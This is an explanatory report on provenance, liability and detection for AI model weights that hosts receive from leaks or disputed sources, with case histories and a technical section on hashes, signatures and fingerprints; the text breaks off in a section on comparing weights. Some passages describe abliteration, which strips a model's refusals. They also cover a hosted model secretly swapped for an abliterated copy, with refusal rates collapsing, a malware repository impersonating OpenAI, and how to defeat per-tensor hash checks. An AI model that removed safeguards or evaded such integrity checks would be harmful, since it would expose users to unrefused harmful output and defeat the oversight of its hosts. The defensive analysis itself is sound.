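# Hosting AI models from leaked or unlawful sources: provenance, liability and safety duties

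## How AI models are hosted and how unlawfully obtained weights reach a host

A trained AI model is a set of files. Most of their bulk is weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model. Model hosting means storing these files, distributing them, or running them for other people. Researchers and companies that do not train their own models depend on it.

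A host rarely makes the models it handles. It gets them from developers, from customers and, in large numbers, from members of the public who upload them under pseudonyms. Some of these people have no right to the files. Since 2022, several developers have found their weights, or links to them, posted on public sites without their consent. Other models come from their lawful owner but are still in dispute because the owner trained them on material that someone else claims. In either case, the host has to ask where the model came from and how copyright, trade secret, sanctions and platform law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom applies to it. A model's provenance is the record of who made it, what they made it from, and by what right each later holder has it.

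### Weights, and open and closed models

Model weights are expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. The French developer Mistral used its entire computing cluster to train the model that leaked in 2024 under the name "miqu". The leaked copy, in miqudev's repository *miqu-1-70b* on the hosting site Hugging Face, consisted of three alternative files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, each small enough to fit on a laptop's drive. The files contain the same weights rounded to different degrees, a form of compression called quantisation. Coarser rounding makes the file smaller but the model less exact.

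A model can run without its developer's involvement. A program loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, passes those numbers through the model's layers by multiplication and addition, and reads off the next fragment of text. It repeats this process for each later fragment. The training data and training cluster are not needed, and the calculations do not check whether the user has permission.

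Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights private. Users reach Anthropic's Claude through an application or an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers, so Anthropic can monitor how the model is used. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reported in 2026 that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had banned their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, publishes the weights, and anyone can then download them, run them on private hardware and alter them. One common alteration is "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

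Open weights can still come with conditions. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) sets terms for using, reproducing, distributing and modifying that model. Gated access falls between open and closed, with the developer giving the files to applicants it has approved. If a closed or gated model leaks, people who obtain the files can technically run, modify and share it as if the developer had published it, and the developer can no longer monitor their use or ban them. The leaked model differs from an open one in that the developer did not permit its release, but the weights do not necessarily show this.

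### Three kinds of host

Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai are repository hosts, where users upload model files for others to download. GitHub opened in 2008 as a site for sharing program code, and Microsoft bought it in 2018. Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 with chatbots and became the most widely used site for sharing models. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) treat these sites as platforms for user-generated content, like video or social media sites. They note that a model differs from a video or a post because it can contain content, since it may have memorised parts of its training material, and is also a tool that people put to uses its uploader never considered.

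An inference host runs the model on its own machines and gives or sells access to the answers, so its customers never need a copy of the weights. Gorwa and Veale describe an early example, Algorithmia, founded in Seattle in 2013, which let outside developers upload algorithms and took a fee whenever a customer queried them.

A compute host rents out machines, and the customer decides what to run on them. In *Might consider attribution*, a Hugging Face discussion about the leaked Mistral model, one user reported running the model on a server he rented for 30 dollars a month, which he had found through the German provider Hetzner's server auctions. Short queries finished in under a minute. Nothing in his account suggests that Hetzner knew he was running the model, and it probably could not have known without inspecting his disk.

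| Kind of host | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Repository host | The files themselves, the uploader's account and description, download counts; not what people do after downloading | Warnings, gating, making a repository private, deletion; no power over copies already downloaded |
| Inference host | The files, the customer's account, and requests and answers as far as its privacy terms allow | Filters, limits on the rate of use, bans, withdrawal of the model for every user at once |
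| Compute host | The customer's identity and payments, the hardware rented, the volume of traffic; the contents of the machine only if it looks inside | Suspension of the account or the machine |

Much of this division follows comments that Hugging Face sent in 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, on the different ways of giving people access to a model. API access lets the operator monitor use and cut users off, although users can often get round a block. A repository host sets rules for the model, not for each use of it. When someone runs a model locally, the deployer can observe much less. Hugging Face noted that subsidised machines rented from cloud companies can widen access drastically, including for uses that go against the spirit of the provider's terms and are hard to detect. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open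 models, but its technical description is not in serious dispute.

One company can fill several of these roles. In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained further on posts from the message board 4chan. Visitors to Hugging Face could download the model or try it in a "playground" on the site, so Hugging Face was both its repository host and its inference host. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the download but switching off the playground and one-click deployment. The staff later blocked access altogether. Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case at the time.

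People also share weights without a host through BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader passes pieces of the file to others and no central company can delete it. Hugging Face pointed out that updating or removing a model shared this way usually depends on other channels. Leaks often start on BitTorrent or an anonymous message board and reach a repository host within hours or days. That host is then the first company the model's developer can contact.

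### Four ways in which a model's source can be unlawful or disputed

Leaked weights are the simplest case. An intruder copies them from the developer's systems, or someone with lawful access, such as a customer's employee, passes them on without permission. The host receives the developer's own files, perhaps compressed or renamed.

In a breach of licence, the developer lawfully publishes the weights or hands them over on conditions, and a later holder redistributes or modifies them outside those conditions. Here too, the files come directly from the developer's, and the uploader may sincerely believe that "open" means "free for any purpose". There is thin evidence of one recent dispute. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post from May 2026, reports that a project called Heretic removed all its derivatives of Meta's Llama models from its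 repositories after a firm acting for Meta sent it a legal notice.

In model extraction, someone queries a closed model many times and trains another model on its answers without the owner's permission. No file leaves the developer. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is an ordinary technique when the owner permits it. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that Anthropic accused Chinese firms in early 2026 of extracting Claude's capabilities through networks of mass accounts. Anthropic competes with these firms, and the entry includes no independent check of the accusation. Extraction is hard for a host to detect because the resulting weights are new numbers, so a search of the host's servers for Claude's files would find nothing even if the accusation were true.

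A developer can also lawfully hold weights that it trained on works or data it had no right to take. The music generator Suno scraped millions of songs and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius, according to a hacker whose material 404 Media published in *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. If the hacker is right, the injured parties are musicians and labels, and Suno has to answer their complaint.

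The law treats these four situations differently, and the possible claimants differ too. If weights are leaked, the claimant is the developer, who will rely on trade secret law, the criminal law on breaking into computers and, if weights qualify for it, copyright. A licence dispute depends on the terms the uploader accepted, and the host may never have been a party to them. Extraction breaches the terms of service that an account holder agreed to, but it is far less clear that the finished model infringes any right enforceable against third parties. If the problem is the training material, the claimants are authors, performers or the people whose data the developer used, and the developer's consent to the hosting does not defeat their claims. For some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, the criminal law applies whether or not anyone complains.

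One set of files can fall under several of these headings. Mistral built its leaked model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so the leaked copy raised questions about Mistral's secrets and, at least in principle, Meta's licence. Resolving the matter with Mistral would not resolve the question about Meta's licence.

### NovelAI and Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating images, developed by the American company Anlatan. In 2022 its image model and part of its code leaked, and people began to offer packages for running them at home. Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a removal notice, which GitHub published that November. The notice covered one repository and 23 forks, which are copies that other users make under their own accounts. Some of the forks had "NovelAI-4chan" in their names.

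Anlatan made two complaints. The repository's introductory text linked to a download of the leaked software, and a folder called "hydra_node" contained a copy of the company's server code. The second complaint was much easier for GitHub to act on, because copyright in program code is well established and Anlatan could identify the exact folder. Whether copyright also protects the model file is an open question, and by Anlatan's own account the repository only linked to that file. Anlatan asked GitHub to remove the whole repository and said it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. GitHub recorded that, before disabling anything, it contacted the owners of some or all of the repositories to let them make changes, and told them how to contest the notice.

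Other complaints may have gone to Google. In the Hugging Face discussion *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a user posted the text of two notices dated 12 November 2022. In them, Anlatan appears to object that leaked NovelAI checkpoints (saved files of weights) were being distributed through notebooks on Colab, a service for running code on Google's machines. Other users in the discussion called the post spam, so it is weak evidence. If the notices are genuine, Anlatan identified the material largely by the names its distributors gave it. In one notice, it cited a notebook's title as a sign of the owner's intent.

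In March 2025, a Hugging Face repository, *animefull latest ckpt*, was still offering what its uploader called "officially leaked models" from NovelAI. By then NovelAI had released some weights itself. The history of *nai-anime-v1-full* shows that the company put its oldest anime model on Hugging Face on 20 August 2024, and NovelAI described the release as one for research and personal use. It did not say whether this was the model that had leaked. If it was, a host that found the old leaked copy in 2025 had found weights that anyone could get lawfully, though only on conditions that the leaked copy did not carry.

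Also in 2022, the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 looked like a leak for a few hours. Stable Diffusion is an image generator that grew out of research at the company Runway and at LMU Munich, and the company Stability AI paid for computing power. When Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, Stability AI asked for its removal. In a thread headed *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c wrote that Stability AI had characterised the model as "a leak of their IP". He said Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had and was still waiting for a formal legal request. Meanwhile, Hugging Face left the files up, marked the repository as disputed, reserved the right to disable it, and asked both companies to state their positions in public.

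Runway's chief executive replied in the thread and denied any breach. He named Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich as the model's developers, pointed to its open licence, and thanked Stability AI for a "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and julien-c closed the thread. No one in the thread explained what the companies had agreed.

Everyone agreed on which model it was and roughly who had trained it. Examining the files could not have settled the dispute, because it concerned a private arrangement that the host had never seen. If Hugging Face had deleted the repository after the first message, it would have removed a model that the complainant soon stopped objecting to. But when a claim is valid, waiting also does harm, because people keep downloading copies that nobody can recall.

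Hugging Face moved faster in a later case involving files of SDXL, a successor model. In another *Legal issue(s)* thread, staff member multimodalart told an uploader that Stability AI had reported leaked material and that the repository would become private under the content policy. The uploader could make it public again after removing the offending files. This time the uploader had no rival claim, and he deleted the folder.

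After the ownership dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 ended, IEEE Spectrum criticised Hugging Face and Civitai for hosting the model and others that may have been trained on real images of child sexual abuse. Runway's right to publish the weights is irrelevant to that criticism.

### LLaMA, 2023

LLaMA was a family of large language models from Meta, in versions of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. From 24 February 2023, Meta offered it to people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a BitTorrent link to the whole package was posted on 4chan a week later. Copies then appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent removal requests.

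GitHub's public archive includes one of those requests, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which the enforcement firm OpSec Online sent on 20 March. It names a single repository, llama-dl. OpSec identified the protected work by a link to the blog post in which Meta had announced LLaMA. It gave GitHub no checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) or other means of testing whether a given file was LLaMA. The notice's accusation of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's material could apply to a repository that held weights or to one that only helped people download them from elsewhere.

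Meta's agent, OpSec, named only the llama-dl repository, but its representative wrote that he or she had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. Because the network had more than a hundred repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403, including the original. Possibly nobody had opened most of the forks. In the NovelAI notice four months earlier, Anlatan had listed its 23 forks one by one, and GitHub had contacted the owners first.

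The surviving record at Hugging Face concerns a Space, a small application that a user builds and Hugging Face runs. The staff member osanseviero reported in his own *Legal issue(s)* thread that Meta had asked for the Space to be removed as an unauthorised distribution of its property. He wrote that Hugging Face was investigating and, as in the Stable Diffusion case, invited both sides to comment in public. He also linked to a parallel discussion on a repository named after LLaMA. A later commenter found that link dead, which is consistent with a removal but does not show whether Hugging Face or the uploader was responsible.

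In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with openly downloadable weights and a published licence. After that, having "Llama" in its name was not enough to make a file suspect. A host would have to find out which Llama model it was and on what terms the uploader had obtained it.

### The miqu model, 2024

Uploaders in the earlier cases mostly advertised what they had, but in the Mistral leak outsiders had to work out what the model was. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that on or about 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev uploaded the files of a language model labelled "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and that an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. Testers found that the model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on the EQ-Bench benchmark.

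Two clues suggested that the model came from Mistral. The repository's description gave the same prompt format that Mistral used, which is the pattern of markers that separates a user's instruction from the rest of the text. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Neither clue is proof, because anyone can adopt a prompt format or choose a suggestive name. Some people suspected that Mistral itself had staged the leak.

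Some proof came from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who stated on the social network X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy. Mensch did not say that the watermark had led Mistral to the customer, so the case is not evidence that watermarks survive a leak or can be used to trace one.

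Mensch proposed a change, titled "Might consider attribution", to the description on the leaker's repository, and the repository's history shows that miqudev accepted it. Mistral did not demand removal, and the files were still there about a year later. Hugging Face's listing labelled each one "Safe", which refers to a scan for malicious code, not to ownership.

This left the model's status unclear. Mensch had called it a leak and asked for credit, but he had not granted a licence. In the thread *Might consider attribution*, some users thanked him as if he had given them the model, one jokingly proposed an "apache-2.0-but-leaked" licence, and another objected that the weights were stolen and that Mistral owed nobody a release. A host would learn from the thread that Mistral knew about the copy and tolerated it for the moment, but not whether it would continue to do so or would also tolerate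 a company selling access to the model.

Others had meanwhile built on the files. A user called 152334H converted the compressed weights back into a format suited to further training, though this did not restore the precision lost in compression. Another user, wolfram, then stacked three overlapping blocks of that version's 80 layers (1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80) to make *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, which has 120 layers and 103 billion weights. wolfram stated openly that the model contains leaked weights, and argued that machine-made weights have no copyright owner who could forbid their use. In August 2026 the model was still available on Hugging Face. If Mistral had asked for only the original repository to be removed, this derived model would have stayed online under its separate account.

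*Senku 70B Full GGUF*, another derivative whose uploader named the leak as its source, also remained downloadable, but its Hugging Face page listed no inference provider that ran it. Low demand explains this just as well as caution among inference hosts would, since the model had 23 downloads in the preceding month.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented leak of 2026 from a leading developer, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, through what the OECD entry calls a packaging error. Futurism's *Rules For Thee*, following the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic then sought to remove more than 8,000 copies. Anthropic stated that the leak had not exposed its models' weights, which was also the understanding in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The code shows how Anthropic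 gets its model to act as an agent, but nobody can use it to run Claude on their own machine without the weights.

Hosts are also targets because they store material that customers have not made public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The system entered through a malicious dataset and reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. At the time of the disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intruder had affected partner or customer data.

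Neither incident involved a confirmed loss of a leading closed model's weights. This is limited reassurance, because the leaks of 2022 to 2024 became known when somebody publicly posted the files or a link to them. A thief who wanted the model for private use would rent machines from a compute host and would not post the files or a link.

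## Records, signatures and customer checks

A host's first evidence of a model's origin is what the uploader supplies with the weights: an account, a licence, a description and sometimes a list of components. A host can check these easily, without examining the weights, but someone with no right to the model can fill in the same fields as its developer.

### What the uploader supplies

A repository host knows the uploader's email address, any other details it required at sign-up, and what else the account has published, which is often very little. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, counted 190,136 accounts with public models on Hugging Face, 61.5% of which had published only one model. The researchers call these accounts "model owners", but say in a footnote that they make no claim about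 whether an account had the legal right to upload its model.

The licence usually comes as a label that the uploader picks from the host's menu. It should also come as a file containing the terms. The model card is a page describing the model's uses, limits and training data. Uploaders mostly write it by hand from a template, though Stalnaker and colleagues found two cards for Microsoft models that Hugging Face's staff had written because Microsoft had not.

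One field on the model card names the base model, from which the uploader made the new one. This is the most useful entry for a licence check because the host can compare the base model's terms with the licence listed for the new model. How the uploader made the new model also matters. For example, Meta's Llama 3 licence allows further training of the model but forbids using its outputs to train a competing one. As of July 2024, the card had no standard way to record which of these an uploader had done.

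A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with the supplier and licence of each. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. SPDX lists a model and its datasets as separate entries and records the relationships between them, such as "trained on". CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own supplier, licence, file hashes and pedigree, meaning what it descends from. An accurate list for the miqu files would have named Mistral as the supplier and Llama 2 as an ancestor, and a host could then have checked Meta's licence directly.

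Neither format can detect whether someone has filled in the list dishonestly. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, point out that these frameworks depend on licence information being present and reliable. Much of this information is missing on Hugging Face.

### Gaps and conflicts in the records

Stalnaker and colleagues collected the records of all 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets publicly listed on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 37.8% of the models declared a licence in machine-readable form. One researcher read the cards of the 100 most downloaded models without a licence label and found that sixteen did have a licence, nine of them only through a link to GitHub. Another 4,419 models had the label "unknown", which Hugging Face offers without guidance on when to use it. In a random sample of 25 models labelled "other", ten had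 blank cards and two had empty licence files.

Uploaders named a parent model even less often, for only 117,245 models (15.4%), and some named it too loosely to identify. In 16,477 references, the uploader left out the parent's account name. Someone who writes "roberta-base" probably means the well-known model from Facebook AI, but 39 other accounts had a model of that name. In 675 cases, the uploader listed a model as its own parent.

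The licences differed in 66,460 (24%) of the 274,104 parent and child pairs that the researchers could examine. In 36,441 of these pairs, both models had licences but shared none. In another 19,435, the parent had a licence and the child declared none. The most common complete switch, with 11,001 cases, was from a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use to Apache 2.0, which allows it. The researchers call these "differences" rather than "incompatibilities" because some combinations are lawful. A developer can also relicense its own work, but a host can automatically detect a switch from a non-commercial licence to Apache 2.0 and ask the uploader about it.

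Later audits found similar gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) used a sample of 128,157 models with a known licence and 188,976 without licence information. Jewitt and colleagues audited 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which let people reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. They found that 95.8% of these models lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. In the same audit, 74.2% of the GitHub applications met both conditions. An earlier audit from the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive terms by relicensing under permissive ones.

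At these rates, missing paperwork is a poor sign that a model is stolen. Large, reputable organisations omit it too. In the 2026 audit, 1.5% of models and datasets from the major Hugging Face organisations had both the text and the notice. A host that held back every model without a licence file would hold back nearly everything. Contradictions are rarer and more informative. Examples include a label that conflicts with the parent model's terms, or a card like wolfram's that openly describes the weights as leaked. Once staff have seen a contradiction, it may also become evidence of what the host knew.

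### Finding a leaked file by its hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing any bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A host can therefore check whether two large files are identical by comparing their digests, and a developer can tell a host what to look for without handing over the model. Meta's agent did not include a digest in its 2023 LLaMA notice to GitHub.

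Suppose that a developer's 14-gigabyte model file leaks. The developer computes the file's 64-character digest and sends it to a repository host that keeps a digest of every file it stores. The digest matches that of a file one account uploaded as "my-first-model", so the host can identify the upload as a copy despite its name.

A second uploader changes one weight from 0.0127 to 0.0128. This changes at most two of the file's 14 billion bytes, and no user would notice a difference in the answers, but the digest now begins c093 and the search does not find the file. A third uploader compresses the model to a little over four bits per weight. The compression program divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight. When the model runs, the software multiplies each code by its block's scale to approximate the original weight. The new file is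 about 4 gigabytes and its bytes are entirely different, so the search does not find it either.

The host can partly overcome this problem by separately hashing each of the model's tensors, the tables of numbers that make up the file. A file often contains several hundred of them.

| What the uploader did | Digest of the whole file | Digests of the separate tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed the file | Matches | All match |
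| Changed one weight | No match | All but one match |
| Split the file into parts, leaving the tensors whole | No match | All match |
| Changed one weight in every tensor | No match | None match |
| Compressed every tensor | No match | None match |

The fourth row is the weak point, because someone who knows about the check can defeat it with a few lines of code, without any loss of quality.

A developer could also compress its own model in all the usual ways and send the host digests of the results. That list would have gaps because the same compression program with the same settings can produce different bytes on another machine, an effect that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured. Small differences in how the machines round intermediate results can change the scales that the program chooses.

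Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, as of August 2026. Two contained no weight file. The other 198 all lacked some of the published information an outsider would need to rebuild a compressed file exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the machine and compiler settings. Rebuilding can still be possible without full disclosure. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the model cards had omitted and rebuilt seven of eight target files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. A patient developer could probably generate many of the likely digests by trial, though not all.

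Fingerprints compare weights or behaviour instead of bytes, and are meant to catch copies that hashes miss. Even an exact hash match shows only that two files are identical. If the developer has since published the model, as NovelAI may have done with its leaked image model, the uploader may have got the same file lawfully.

### What a signature proves

A digest is only as trustworthy as its source, since anyone who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the digest printed beside it. A digital signature ties the digest to a signer. The signer computes the signature with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced it.

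The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a model-signing specification that applies this to a whole folder of model files. It works with Sigstore, a framework for signing software. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The signing tool computes a digest of each file in the folder and puts the digests in a list.
2. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as a work email account, and receives a certificate that links the account to a new, short-lived key. A developer that prefers to manage its own long-lived key can use that instead.
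3. The tool signs the list and, as *Sentry* (2025) describes, bundles the signature with the certificate or public key needed to check it.
4. For signatures made with a short-lived key, Sigstore adds an entry to a public log called Rekor, where *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) places the later check.
5. The host recomputes the digests of the files it received, compares them with the list, checks the signature, and checks that the signing account is the one it expected.

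If every step succeeds, the host knows that someone in control of that account or key signed these files, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not know whether the signer had any right to distribute them. If miqudev had signed the leaked Mistral files, for example, the signature would still have been valid.

A developer's signature does not prove that an upload was authorized. Suppose a developer signs its weights before giving them to an early customer, and an employee of the customer posts the whole folder online. The signature is still valid and shows the host that the files are genuinely the developer's. If the developer has never released the model, that is a reason for alarm.

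Signed records can cover how a model was built as well as its files. SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built, has a format for recording who ran the build, with what instructions and from which inputs. For a derived model, such a record could identify the parent by its digest. The host would then have an account of the model's ancestry that nobody but the uploader could alter, but it would still be relying on the uploader's word that the account was true.

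Compression also breaks the link between a model and its developer's signature. The developer signs the original weights, but a third party often makes the compressed copy that people run. The third party can sign its own file, but Liu and Tsai observe that someone who has secretly altered the model can produce an equally valid signature. Linking the copy to the original requires repeating the compression and comparing digests, but publishers rarely record enough information to do this.

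Few of these checks happen automatically. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue under the OpenSSF specification, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. Hosts can therefore infer little about a model from a missing signature, and a valid one protects them only if they check it.

### When a familiar name leads to the wrong model

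Many hosts and developers fetch models by name, without using hashes or signatures. On Hugging Face, the name consists of an account name and a model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deletes an account, anyone can register its name. A stranger who does this and recreates the old model name receives requests meant for the original model.

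Transfers create a less visible version of the problem. When an owner moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working and its users have no reason to update it. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's files without interruption.

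Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI offered Hugging Face models from accounts that no longer existed, with a green tick to show that Google had verified the models could run there. The team registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to the team's own servers. When the team deployed the model through Vertex AI, it gained access to the environment where the model ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The team also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names available for re-registration.

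Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. Anyone who fetches models can also protect themselves by "pinning", which means requesting one exact revision by its commit identifier. Git, which Hugging Face uses to store versions, computes that identifier by hashing the contents, so a stranger who takes over the name cannot feasibly put different files behind the same identifier.

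In the next case, the attacker copied a current model's name under a different account instead of using an abandoned name. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text, in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) gives its address as openai/privacy-filter, while the impostor used Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer identified malicious code in the impostor's repository on 7 May, according to its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

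The impostor had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that started this was named "_verify_checksum_integrity", so a user skimming the code might have taken it for a hash check.

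The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-made. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. A reviewer who compared its model card with OpenAI's would have found them nearly identical and been reassured. The account name showed that the repository wasn't OpenAI's, but only to someone who knew which account OpenAI used.

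Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* states that an intruder replaced the inference host's deployment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a publicly available abliterated copy. The copy ran under the original model's name from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours. The intruder left the rest of the serving setup unchanged.

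Prime Intellect later tested the substitute. Its scores on two tests of capability, GPQA Diamond and τ-bench, were unaffected. On three sets of prompts that a safe model should mostly refuse, the results were very different:

| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

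The company reported these figures itself, but they fit the pattern expected from abliteration. A customer who monitored only answer quality would not have noticed a problem.

Recomputing the digests of the weights on the server would have exposed the swap, provided the check ran somewhere the intruder could not reach. That condition may be hard to meet. OpenRouter, which had been routing requests to the endpoint, told customers that the attacker had administrative access, according to an email quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*. Prime Intellect has not explained how the attacker got in.

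The company also keeps no log of requests. It found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any, which is good for customers' privacy. But without a log, it cannot find the answers that the original model would have refused to give. It contacted the affected customers and recommended that those who relied on the model's refusals review their own records.

### When the customer brings the weights

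A compute host receives no model card and usually no model name. It can check the customer, but it has to rely on what the customer says about the model.

Customer identification means collecting a name, an address and payment details, and verifying them against an independent source, such as an identity document or a company register. For a company, the check may also cover its owners. A verified identity tells the host whom to hold responsible, and a developer or the police whom to pursue. It does not show whether the weights were obtained lawfully, because a properly registered company can run a stolen model. Resellers weaken the check further, because the compute host may know only the reseller.

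Hosts usually cover the weights with a warranty, a promise in the contract that a stated fact is true. The customer warrants that it has the right to use whatever it loads onto the machine. If that is false, the host can sue for breach and, if the contract allows, suspend the service. Most of these warranties cover "content" in general, and customers accept them with a click. A host that wants more can ask the customer to name the model, attach the licence and give the digest of the weights. This takes little effort if the model came from a public repository. A customer with leaked weights has to refuse or tell a specific lie, which is easier to disprove later than a general assurance.

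An indemnity is a customer's promise to cover the host's losses if someone else, such as the model's developer, makes a claim against the host. It moves the cost to the customer, but the host remains liable because the developer never agreed to the contract and can still sue. Its value depends on the customer's ability to pay, so an indemnity from a shell company set up to run a leaked model is worth almost nothing. The contract may also cap the amount, and courts are generally reluctant to enforce an indemnity for the host's own deliberate wrongdoing.

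The host could also inspect the disk, but privacy and confidentiality make this difficult. Business customers use rented machines for trade secrets, medical records and their own unreleased models, and cloud contracts commonly restrict the host's access to customer content. When the host processes personal data for a customer, EU and UK data protection law generally requires it to act only on the customer's documented instructions. Customers can also encrypt their files, and some hardware encrypts a machine's memory while it runs so that the host cannot read it.

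The same kind of hardware may offer a way around the conflict. Liu and Tsai describe trusted execution environments, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In principle, a customer could use the hardware to certify the digest of the loaded weights, and the host could compare that digest with a list of known leaks without reading anything else. The check would have every weakness of hashing, including missing a copy with one altered weight, and customers would need a reason to agree to it.

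The US federal government has proposed compulsory identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud providers. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, instructed the Department of Commerce to propose the checks, and Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would require providers and their foreign resellers to run a written identification programme and collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. A second part would require reports to Commerce when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. That part came from Executive Order 14110, of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place.

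By mid-2025 the US Commerce Department had not issued a final rule, so the proposed rule did not bind providers. As drafted, the identification programme would cover foreign customers' identities and how they pay, but would not require providers to ask where a customer's weights came from. It also would not cover a US customer running a leaked model once the provider had established that the customer was not foreign.

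## Comparing a suspect model with known models

When hashes no longer match, a host can often tell whether one model derives from another by comparing their fingerprints, which are features of a model's weights or behaviour that stay recognisable when the bytes change.

Some tests compare the models' weights, some compare their answers, and some look for a mark that the developer planted. The choice depends on access to the suspect model. A repository host has the suspect model's files and can run any of these tests, provided it has something to compare the files with. A developer who thinks a paid service is running its leaked model can only send questions to the service and read the answers.

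### Comparing the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers. Two companies that train the same design of model on the same text start from different random numbers, so their finished weights do not closely match, even where the models give similar answers. Someone who trains an existing model further starts from its finished weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the new weights still closely match the old ones.

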